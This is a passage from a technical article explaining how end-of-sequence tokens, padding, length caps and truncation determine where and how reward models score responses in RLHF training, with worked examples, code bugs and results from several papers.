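# How End-of-Sequence Tokens and Truncation Affect Reward Model Scores

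## How a reward model scores a finished response

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on tasks where people can say which of two answers they prefer but cannot write down a rule for a good one. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser then makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one of a larger set of techniques used after a model's initial training on web text.

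Most reward models compute a score at the end of the text, at or next to a special token that marks the response as complete. How the text ends therefore affects the score more than a reader might expect.

### Tokens, padding and the length cap

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model writes by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text. Token counts depend on the vocabulary. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. The human-written summaries had at most 48 tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary and at most 53 with the vocabulary of the Pythia models they trained.

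The vocabulary also contains an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the software stops generating when the policy produces it. Otherwise, as Lambert explains, the model continues until it runs out of context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. In chat models, the EOS token is often the marker that closes the assistant's message, and the exact symbol differs between model families. Before reinforcement learning, developers train the model on example responses that each end with an EOS token, so it learns to predict that token like any other. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with classic reinforcement learning, where the environment usually determines when an episode ends. In a language model, the policy determines the episode's length, so training can change it.

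Computers process responses in batches with rows of equal length, so the software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens and keeps a mask that marks which tokens are real. Huang and colleagues pad prompts on the left, so that generation can begin right after the prompt's last token, and pad the prompt-response pairs for reward model training on the right. They advise against the common shortcut of using the EOS token as the padding token too, because the software then masks out the real EOS token along with the padding. As a result, the model does not learn to end a summary and often keeps writing.

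Developers also cap the number of tokens the policy may generate in one response, and these caps have grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had a cap of about 1,000 tokens, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 1,024. For the reasoning model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek began with a cap of 32,768 tokens and doubled it after 8,200 training steps. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point, which suggests that the old cap had been cutting off useful reasoning. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a cap of 81,920 tokens. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) allows sequences of 131,072 tokens, and most of the runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) have a context of 258,048, although a context has to hold more than a single response.

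Truncated responses, which hit the cap before the policy produces an EOS token, are still common. In *PAEC* (2026), with a cap of 3,072 tokens, they made up about a tenth of responses at the start of training. *GlyphBench* (2026) tested reasoning puzzles with a cap about ten times as large, 32,000 tokens, and the base model still hit it in 22.55% of its responses. Reinforcement learning reduced that to 6.54%. The base model's responses averaged only about 12,100 tokens overall, which implies that the ones it finished averaged roughly 6,000. Many of the truncated responses were therefore probably not close to finishing, since they had already run to several times that length.

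### From preference pairs to one number

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model that they have already trained on example responses. At every position in a text, such a model computes a long vector, the hidden state, and a final layer converts this vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Developers remove that layer and put in a linear layer with a single output:

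$$r_\phi(x,y) = w^\top h_T + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $h_T$ is the hidden state at the score position $T$, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\phi$ stands for all the reward model's weights together. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each position reflects only the tokens up to that point, and only the hidden state at the last token reflects the whole response. Lambert's sample code uses the last token that is not padding, which in a finished response is the EOS token. The layer can also return a number at any other position, so code that picks the wrong position may not crash.

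Training requires pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The labels can also come from an AI. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using the model DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and keeping 66,000 pairs in which the average verdict was clear.

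The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these labels to scores. It takes the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ to be

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

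For example, Huang and colleagues' largest reward model scored two summaries of a Reddit post about a troubled relationship. It gave the human-written summary −1.66 and a summary by the model before reinforcement learning −3.42. The difference is 1.76, and $\sigma(1.76)$ is about 0.85, so the reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer the human summary 85% of the time. If the labeller prefers the human summary, the loss is 0.16. If the labeller prefers the model's summary, the loss is 1.92, and the update is much larger and pushes the two scores towards each other.

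The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a score of −1.66 does not mean "bad" in any absolute sense. Developers set the zero point by convention. For both InstructGPT and the Reddit summaries, they shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations average 0. Any constant that an engineer later adds to a score or substitutes for one has to be interpreted on that scale.

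Even for finished responses, the score is noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy. Huang and colleagues' largest model reached about 69% accuracy on its validation pairs, and its predicted probabilities did not match the observed frequencies well, so the 85% above is a rough estimate. They also computed the loss only from the score at the EOS token, which makes the score of an unfinished text unreliable.

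### From the score to the policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT used, gives a reward to each token of the response. In the usual set-up nearly all of these rewards are small costs, and the reward model's score arrives only at the last token:

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

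The policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm compares the probabilities they assign to the token. Its sum over a response, averaged over many responses, estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the copy. This KL penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. Its strength $\beta$ was 0.02 for InstructGPT and 0.05 for the Reddit summaries. At 0.05, the penalty is about 0.035 for a token to which the policy assigns probability 0.5 and the copy assigns 0.25. In one logged example from Huang and colleagues, the score at the EOS token is 4.50 and every other entry is a per-token KL term.

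PPO uses a value function to let the score at the last token influence earlier tokens. This is another network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus this prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has moved by a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value when the response was sampled.

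Most implementations use a refinement, generalized advantage estimation, that gives less weight to surprises further ahead. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise at the EOS token counts for 0.6% of its size at a token 100 positions earlier ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$), and the rest of the information has to reach that token through the value function. This may partly explain why *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than the alternative algorithm described next when $\lambda$ was 0.95, but came close to it when $\lambda$ was 1.0.

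That alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* and does without the value function. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in that work, 16 for R1-Zero), and the advantage of each response is its reward compared with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.27, so the advantages are 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. If the last response instead scores 0.5, the advantages become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The third response's advantage has fallen from 0 to −0.82, so training would now discourage it, although its text and score are the same. The score a pipeline assigns to one unusual response therefore also affects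 the advantages of the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes. If 15 of 16 responses score 1 and one scores 0, that one gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get 0.26 each. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group in which most responses receive the same score contributes little to the update, no matter how many are wrong.

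GRPO keeps a KL penalty but moves it from the reward to the training loss. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this matters for length because PPO penalises the KL divergence accumulated over the whole response, which may implicitly penalise long responses and keep them from growing.

When an answer can be checked directly, a rule or a test replaces the reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a mathematical answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while code has to pass a set of tests. This kind of check has no score position, but it must be able to find the answer in the text. Its result goes into the same advantage formula.

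### Ended, capped or cut

Three different events can end a text in this process, and people often use "truncated" for more than one of them. For example, if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" has seven tokens and the response "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney." has eight, or nine with its EOS token.

| Event | What the policy produces | What the reward model receives after the prompt |
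|---|---|---|
| The policy ends its response (cap of 12 tokens) | The capital is Canberra, not Sydney. + EOS | The capital is Canberra, not Sydney. + EOS |
| The length cap ends it (cap of 6 tokens) | The capital is Canberra, not | The capital is Canberra, not |
| The scorer's input is cut (cap of 12, scorer limit of 13 tokens in total) | The capital is Canberra, not Sydney. + EOS | The capital is Canberra, not |

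With a cap of 12 tokens, the policy generates the EOS token as its ninth token and generation stops, with padding filling the rest of the row if the batch needs it. With a cap of 6, the software stops generation after "not", truncating the response. Truncation would be harder to spot with a cap of 8, because the sentence would be complete, including its full stop. The response would still count as truncated because generation would have stopped before the policy could produce the EOS token.

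When the scorer's input is cut, the policy has already finished its answer, and other software shortens the text to fit the reward model's limit. The reward model receives the same 13 tokens as it does under the cap of 6, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The training system can distinguish them because its record of the policy's output contains an EOS token only when the policy finished. Under GRPO, the resulting advantage applies to all nine tokens that the policy wrote, including the three that the reward model never received. If the software cuts from the left instead, it keeps the EOS token but removes the first words of the question.

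Input truncation can also happen before the policy writes anything. Huang and colleagues limit prompts to 512 tokens. If a post is too long, they remove its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence, which shortens one prompt from 519 tokens to 449. InstructGPT's developers avoided the problem by discarding prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens but set no limit when scoring. Scoring therefore uses the whole input, but the reward model may receive texts longer than any it was trained on.

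The code for the Reddit summaries uses "truncate" in another sense. Its generator always samples the full 53 tokens, even after an EOS token has appeared. A later step "truncates" the output at the EOS token and overwrites the rest with padding, so a response truncated in this sense is a finished one.

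## Finding the token at which the score is read

Between the policy's output and the final score there is a short stretch of bookkeeping code. It usually works like this:

1. The policy samples tokens until it produces an EOS token or reaches the length cap. Some code ignores the EOS token at this stage and always samples a fixed number of tokens.
2. The software finds the first EOS token in the response and discards everything after it.
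3. It fills the rest of the row with padding tokens.
4. The reward model processes the prompt and the response together and returns one number for each position.
5. A selection rule keeps the number at the score position and drops the others.

The reward model processes text from left to right, so tokens after the EOS token cannot change the score at that token. The second step still matters because many selection rules locate the EOS token by the padding that follows it.

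### First padding token minus one

Huang and colleagues use such a rule for their Reddit summaries. Their code finds the first padding token and goes back one place, and if there is no padding it takes the last token. For a single response, the rule amounts to this:

```
def score_position(response, pad):
    for i, token in enumerate(response):
        if token == pad:
            return i - 1
    return len(response) - 1    # no padding found
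```

The table applies it to the answer about Australia's capital from the previous section, counting places from 0.

| Case | Row | First padding token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, cap of 12 tokens | The capital is Canberra , not Sydney . EOS pad pad pad | 9 | 8, the EOS token |
| Truncated, cap of 6 tokens | The capital is Canberra , not | none | 5, the word "not" |
| Finished, cap of 12, EOS doubles as padding | The capital is Canberra , not Sydney . EOS EOS EOS EOS | 8 | 7, the full stop |

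The rule works as intended for the finished response, but for the truncated one it returns the position of "not", and without a further check the pipeline would use the number there as the score. Huang and colleagues discard the number if the last token is not an EOS token, and they suspect that OpenAI's code replaced it with a fixed −1. The check has to look for the EOS token rather than for padding, because a finished response can also have no padding. The one here would fill its row exactly if the cap were 9 tokens.

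When the EOS token is also the padding token, the function's search for the first padding token finds the real EOS token. The function therefore selects the position one token too early, at the full stop, and raises no error.

The search also has to start after the prompt. Software usually pads prompts on the left before generation, so a search of the whole row would find padding at position 0 and return −1, which in Python means the last item in the row. Conversations with several turns can cause a similar error. If earlier answers end with the EOS token and that token is also used for padding, a search from the beginning would stop at the end of the first answer, and the score would leave out everything after it.

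Using the same token for EOS and padding can cause trouble even before the selection rule runs. In an October 2023 post about OpenAI's first RLHF code, Huang and colleagues give sample code that builds the mask by comparing each token with the padding token, then overwrites every match with token 0. This is safe because they use a separate padding token. If EOS were the padding token, the same lines would erase the real EOS token, and the reward model would have no sign that the response had ended. Recording the mask when the software adds the padding avoids this problem, because the mask then depends on token positions, not token values.

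Padding also shifts tokens along the row, and language models use position numbers to track word order, so the software has to number the real tokens as if the padding were absent. The 2023 post gives an example with a one-token prompt, two padding tokens and a three-token response. The correct position numbers are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the first response token gets number 1, as though it directly followed the prompt. With correct numbering, it hardly matters which side the padding is on. In Huang and colleagues' later work on summaries, the largest reward model's average score differed by about 0.0005 between left and right padding, while the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9 on validation data.

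### Last token, EOS token or the token before it

OpenAI's 2019 code trained models to continue book passages in a given style, such as more descriptive prose. As Huang and colleagues describe it, each row had 64 prompt tokens and 24 response tokens, and the code always took the score from the last of these 88 tokens. It did not use the EOS token. The generator kept sampling after an EOS token, and the code then cut the response at the first full stop from token 16 onwards, which roughly marked the end of a sentence, and filled the remaining places with padding.

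The last position in the row therefore often held a padding token. This seems to have been harmless because of an unusual feature of OpenAI's model code. In an example in the post, the output at each padding position is an exact copy of the output at the last real token before it. If the reward model behaved the same way, the score at position 88 was the score for the final full stop. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library does not copy outputs this way. When Huang and colleagues repeated the example with it, the outputs matched almost exactly at the real tokens but differed at the padding positions. A developer who used the "last token" rule with that library and padded on the right would get scores from padding positions.

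Huang and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of OpenAI's later code for summarising Reddit posts. According to their 2023 post, the code stops sampling at the EOS token and takes the score from the token before it. According to their 2024 paper, the code samples a fixed 48 tokens, then cuts at the EOS token and takes the score from the EOS token itself. Both descriptions point to specific lines of code. The disagreement about the score position may come from the off-by-one problem in the table above, since "one before the padding" is the EOS token if the code keeps that token and the last word or full stop if it does not.

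In their own code, Huang and colleagues take the score from the EOS token. They add that another special token could serve this purpose, and cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that OpenAI's newer GPT systems use a dedicated reward token. Presumably the pipeline adds this token after the response. Even a truncated response would then have a token at which to read the score, so the pipeline would need another way to detect truncation.

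Whether the score is read at the EOS token or at the token before it affects what the score can measure. Suppose the cap is 8 tokens and the policy's answer reaches it after "Sydney." without an EOS token. At the full stop, the reward model has processed the same tokens as it has for the finished answer, so the two scores read there are identical. A reward model whose score is read at the token before EOS therefore cannot reward or penalise the decision to stop there. If the score is read at the EOS token, the model has that token in its input, but a response without one has no proper position for reading the score.

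Either design can work if reward model training and policy training use the same one, because the training loss adjusts the output only at the chosen position. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a response scores 0.24 at its closing question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. The size of this gap depends on the text, so reading the wrong token can change how responses rank, which a constant gap would not do. The zero point would also be off, because Huang and colleagues set it from scores at EOS tokens.

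The text around the score position also has to be formatted the same way at every stage. Huang and colleagues put a space before every response and an EOS token after it, both in the initial training on example summaries and in reward model training. If a pipeline later omits the EOS token or adds a second one, the reward model receives an ending that was absent from its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids choosing a score position altogether. This method trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is

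$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

so every token contributes, and the EOS token is one term among many. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data in the same order. The implicit reward predicted human preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model at all three model sizes. They suspect that the spread of the loss over all tokens is one reason, but they name two others, the $\beta$ term and the difficulty of changing many token probabilities at once. They did not test the three separately.

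### Missing, mismatched and duplicate EOS tokens

All of these rules assume that the policy produces one EOS token at the end and that the software recognises it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, list three faults that break this assumption. Their paper is mainly about a method for training a policy on absolute scores, but they found these faults in public code while trying to replicate earlier results. They call the effects of such pitfalls on performance "non-negligible" but do not give a figure for each.

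The first fault, which Huang and colleagues warn against, is using EOS as padding when training the policy on example responses. The habit goes back to GPT and GPT-2, which have no padding token. Huang and colleagues explain that their initial training required no padding because developers joined documents with EOS tokens between them and cut the result into blocks of equal length. Developers who later needed a padding token often reused EOS. If the code identifies padding by the token alone, it then leaves the real EOS token out of the loss as well.

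Matrenok and colleagues found this fault in the supervised training code of TRL, Hugging Face's library for further training pretrained language models. The library's examples used EOS as the padding token, and models trained that way kept generating. An older page of the *TRL documentation* warned users to keep the two tokens different. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoided the problem by using the token for unknown words as padding for Llama 2 and Mistral models. Huang and colleagues report that, with a separate padding token, their final model always learned to end its summaries.

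According to Matrenok and colleagues, the developers of TRL have fixed this fault. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the guide to version 1.12.0, states that EOS is still the default padding token if the user does not set one. It describes the training targets as a copy of the input tokens, with the padding positions excluded. Excluding padding by position would keep the real EOS token in the loss even when the padding uses the same token, so the default need not bring the fault back. Code that identifies padding by comparing tokens can still have the fault.

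The consequences also vary more than the warnings suggest. In the forum post *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 pointed out that a published model's training recipe excluded the end markers from the loss in this way. Yet the model still seemed able to end its turns. One possible explanation is that excluding a token from the loss only stops the model from learning when to produce it during that training. A model that had already learned to stop could keep the ability, while one that had to learn a new end marker would have more difficulty learning to stop.

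*VoidPadding* (2026) studies the opposite of the failure described above, in masked diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a whole response at once instead of writing from left to right. In these models, the EOS tokens used as padding remain part of what the model learns to predict. In a test on LLaDA-8B-Base, the predicted probability of an EOS token at each position closely followed the share of training responses that had already ended by then. The model had learned typical response lengths, and such models can produce a very short answer followed by a long run of EOS tokens. The paper calls EOS padding safe in ordinary left-to-right models. Their generation stops at the first EOS token, so whatever they have learned about later ones has no effect. Using one token for both padding and EOS is therefore fairly harmless for generation in left-to-right models, as long as the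 real EOS token stays in the loss.

Truncation can also remove the EOS token from a training example. By default, TRL's supervised trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, according to Hugging Face. A longer example loses its ending, including the EOS token, so the policy can't learn from it how to finish a long answer. If a developer then allows responses of 8,000 tokens in reinforcement learning, many responses may be truncated for this reason alone.

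The second fault on Matrenok and colleagues' list is a mismatch between two EOS tokens. A base model typically uses one token to separate documents, and later training on conversations introduces another to end each answer. If the model's configuration file still lists the old one, the policy produces the new token correctly, but the generator does not recognise it and continues to the length cap. Matrenok and colleagues report that several popular models, such as the Magpie-Align models, had this fault when downloaded. In reinforcement learning, it would make nearly every response appear truncated. It would also corrupt the second step of the pipeline, because the software would search for an EOS token that the policy no longer uses.

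The error is in the settings of individual models, so no single change to a library can fix it. TRL now offers tools for it. One, described in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, copies a conversation format from one model to another and sets the same EOS token throughout. For models that already come with a format, including some Qwen base models, Hugging Face still tells users to set the matching EOS token themselves.

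The third fault is a duplicate EOS token. Matrenok and colleagues found that TRL's DPO code added an EOS token to responses that already had one, and the fault was still present when they wrote in 2025. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the trainer has since been refactored and now applies the conversation format automatically, but that does not establish whether the extra token is gone. The documentation of EasyDeL, another training library, specifies that its DPO code also appends an EOS token to every response "in any case". Users can check for duplicates by printing one processed example and counting its EOS tokens.

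In DPO, a duplicate EOS token adds one more term to the sum for each response. These terms are probably similar for the preferred and rejected responses, so much of the effect should cancel. With an ordinary reward model, the duplicate can change where the score is read. A rule that picks the token just before the first padding token reads the score at the second EOS token, while a rule that searches for the first EOS token ignores the duplicate. The two rules agree on every normal response, so a developer could test both on clean data and notice no difference.

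Matrenok and colleagues observed the most bugs in libraries that try to support the most uses, because their frequent new features often introduce errors. They recommend more thorough automatic tests. For EOS handling, such a test could be as simple as the three rows in the table above.

### End markers from chat templates

Chat templates are a common source of duplicate EOS tokens, and they can also hide truncation. A chat template is a small program that joins a list of messages into one text and marks who is speaking and where each message ends. Microsoft's Phi-3 models had a template that put an end marker and a line break after every message. Unless the user set it to open a new answer, it also added an EOS token at the end of the text.

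A user objected to that last token in the forum thread *Why is EOS token added at the end of chat template?*. These models also used EOS as the padding token, so a text that ended with it looked right-padded, and generation failed. The developers replied that they had meant the token for fine-tuning, and removed it from the template but kept the end marker after each message. The token just before the padding is then the line break, so the rule "first padding token minus one" would read the score at the line break. That is acceptable if the reward model was trained on texts in the same format.

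The template adds the end marker whether the message was finished or cut off. This matters when the policy and the reward model come from different families and do not share a vocabulary, because the pipeline then has to convert the policy's tokens to plain text, usually dropping special tokens, and put the text into the reward model's template as a complete message.

With the cap of 6 tokens, the policy outputs "The capital is Canberra, not" without an EOS token. After conversion, the reward model receives the same words followed by an end marker. The selection rule therefore finds a normal score position, and a check at this stage doesn't detect a missing end marker. The reward model can still give a low score because the sentence breaks off, but that now depends entirely on how it scores the text. With a cap of 8 tokens, the sentence is complete, and the converted text is identical to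 that of the finished answer.

This problem does not arise if the reward model can use the policy's tokens directly. The sample log in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* shows each response followed by its own EOS token and padding, with the score alongside. The trainer also counts the EOS tokens that the policy generates, to indicate how many responses are complete. If a response must be converted to plain text, the pipeline has to record beforehand whether the policy produced an EOS token, because the text no longer contains that information.

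## What the score means when the response is unfinished

A reward model returns a score for any text, finished or not. The meaning of a truncated response's score depends on how the pipeline computes it. The pipeline can read the reward model's output at the last token the policy generated, which is not an EOS token. It can append an EOS token to the truncated text and read the score there. It can also replace the reward model with a general-purpose language model that grades the response according to written instructions.

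### Outputs that the training loss ignores

Reward model training uses one output per response. If $o_k = w^\top h_k + b$ is the output at token $k$, the score is $o_T$, the output at the EOS token, and the Bradley-Terry loss contains no other output from that response. Its derivative with respect to the others is therefore zero:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_k} = 0 \quad \text{for every } k < T$$

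Two reward models that give the same score at every EOS token have the same loss, even if their scores differ at every other token, so training gives no reason to prefer either one.

The outputs at other positions are not random, because they come from the same weights and every update aimed at the EOS token changes them too. The computation at the EOS token also uses intermediate results from earlier tokens, so computing evidence about quality along the way helps the model score the full response. But training does not require the final layer to turn that evidence into a sensible score at, for example, the twentieth token.

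Huang and colleagues show the outputs of a reward model with 1 billion parameters along one summary. The table gives a selection, in the order of the text:

| Token | Output |
|---|---|
| with | −5.85 |
| GF | −4.99 |
| for | −7.04 |
| leave | −4.63 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

They report that outputs before the EOS token are almost always negative, for every policy and every reward model they trained. Their zero point applies only at the EOS token, and scores at other tokens have no fixed zero point. If the length cap had stopped this summary after "leave", a pipeline that didn't check for an EOS token would have read −4.63 instead of 0.65. That gap is about three times the standard deviation (1.66) of validation scores for reward models of this size.

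In this case the mistake would penalize truncation, by an amount that depends on the word where the cap cut off the response. The loss would equally allow a reward model whose outputs before the EOS token are mostly positive, and with that model the same mistake would reward truncation.

Huang and colleagues call the reward of a response without an EOS token "undefined", but the score can still seem reasonable for the text, as it does for two of the sample summaries they scored with their largest reward model. One, a repetitive text from the base model, breaks off at "You're in a" and scores −6.72. The other, from a DPO model, ends with a complete question and scores 1.35, well above the human-written summary's −1.66.

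### Training every token to predict the final score

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) found that the outputs of standard reward models partway through a response predict poorly which of two responses is preferred. The test used a held-out tenth of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public set of about 80,000 response pairs. Nikulkov compared the outputs for the two responses in each pair, first at the last token and then at the midpoint. Standard reward models picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time at the last token, but only 48% to 60% of the time at the midpoint, where guessing would give 50%.

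The proposed remedy, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains the output at each token to equal the expected final score, given the text so far:

$$o_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,o_T \mid x, y_{\le k}\,\right]$$

To do this, it adds two terms to the usual loss for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{look}} = \sum_{k<T} \big(o_k - \text{sg}[o_T]\big)^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<T} \big(o_k - \text{sg}[o_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

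The first term, lookahead consistency, pulls every output towards the final score. Because the average minimizes squared error, this term trains the model to output the expected final score. Suppose many training responses share an opening, and half of them end with a score of 2 and half with −1. The model's input is the same for all of them at that point, so the output with the smallest loss is 0.5. The second term, smoothness, pulls each output towards the next one, assuming that most tokens change a response's quality only a little. In the main experiments, the first term has a weight of 0.01 and the second 0.1. Neither term needs additional labels or changes to the network.

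The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means the update treats the bracketed value as a fixed target, so the earlier output moves towards the later one but not the reverse. Nikulkov writes that last-token accuracy degrades faster without stop-gradient, but the paper's tables show the opposite for large weights. With only the lookahead term at a weight of 1.0, last-token accuracy was 72.8% with stop-gradient and 83.8% without, so the two table captions may be swapped. Either way, too much weight on the intermediate tokens makes the last-token score, the one that matters for finished responses, less accurate.

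With the small weights of the main experiments, that damage was negligible:

| Base model | Last token, standard | Last token, TCRM | Midpoint, standard | Midpoint, TCRM | Midpoint, DPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
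| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |

The improvement at the midpoint depends heavily on the base model. The largest model reached 88.9%, but the 1.7B model gained only about five points. The last column shows a reward model trained with a DPO-style loss, whose score is a sum over all tokens. It did fairly well at the midpoint without either extra term, and beat TCRM on three of the four smallest models. But its accuracy at the last token was 6 to 11 points lower than that of the standard models.

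TCRM's intermediate outputs are forecasts, as one of Nikulkov's examples shows. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the response "Rome" gets the highest final score. If the response continues with "also known as The Eternal City", the score first drops, then partly recovers once the addition turns out to be correct. A length cap that cut the response off in the middle of that phrase would leave it with the low score, although nothing in the text was wrong.

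A forecast also depends on which policy generates the rest of the response. TCRM learns from the continuations in its training data, all of which come from responses that ended. A policy that tends to repeat itself until it reaches the cap would continue quite differently. In tests on other datasets, midpoint accuracy fell roughly in step with last-token accuracy. A Llama-based model trained on the Skywork data had a midpoint accuracy of 84.6% on that data but 58.0% on the Helpful-Harmless dataset, where its last-token accuracy was only 62.6%.

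Even on familiar data, the outputs are not true expectations. If they were, the error would be uncorrelated with the forecast. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so high forecasts tend to be too low and low ones too high. The error shrinks towards the end of a response but does not reach zero, because the score often jumps at the EOS token. Until then, the policy could still add a mistake or a missing fact. So a truncated response that lacks only its EOS token can get a noticeably different score from the finished one.

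PPO's value function also predicts the final reward from a partial text. Huang and colleagues start theirs as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions have the same arbitrary negative values as those in the token table above. In Nikulkov's runs, a value function that started from a standard reward model needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. A frozen TCRM model could serve as the value function from the first step, and it cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. This is good evidence that the forecasts are useful for assigning credit to tokens, but not that they should be the reward for truncated responses. The policy would then get credit for an ending it never wrote, so a response with a good start would lose little reward by reaching the length limit.

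### Reward models trained on half-length responses

An earlier result seems to contradict the near-random accuracy at the midpoint. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of both responses in every training pair and trained ordinary reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from the small model gemma-2b-it. They tested these models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

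| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Using only the first half of each response worked as well or nearly as well as using the full data, and on one dataset it worked better. Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal in preference data is mostly in the early tokens. They included the SHP dataset, in which people wrote the responses, to rule out that this is specific to machine-written text.

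The totals are stable, but accuracy in individual categories changed a lot. With the Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on the benchmark's chat category fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Nearly all of the gain on the RLHFlow data came from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. The average stayed flat partly because opposite changes cancelled out, so it would be risky to assume that half a response is enough for any particular kind of task.

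The two papers used the same Skywork dataset, so the data cannot explain why one found a strong signal in the first half of the response and the other found almost none. They differ in where the loss applies. Qi and colleagues cut the response and trained on the output at its new end, so the model had to learn to score the response from its early text. Nikulkov's standard models had a loss only at the original end, so the midpoint test read an output that training had never used. When TCRM put a loss on the earlier tokens too, midpoint accuracy on the same data rose to as much as 88.9%. The early text carries much of the information, but standard training never requires the model's output there to reflect it.

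The half-length result therefore shows that the first half of a response is often enough to learn what people prefer, but it is little help in understanding how truncated responses are scored. In that training data, both responses in every pair break off early, so the model never learns that a finished response is better than an unfinished one. Because the cut is a percentage of each response's length, the longer response also stays longer, and a reward model can still use length as a cue. A fixed length cap removes that difference whenever both responses reach it.

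Qi and colleagues warn against treating their result as a recommendation. They describe training on truncated data as "shallow alignment" that improves benchmark results but may take models further from what people value.

### Places where partial text can be scored

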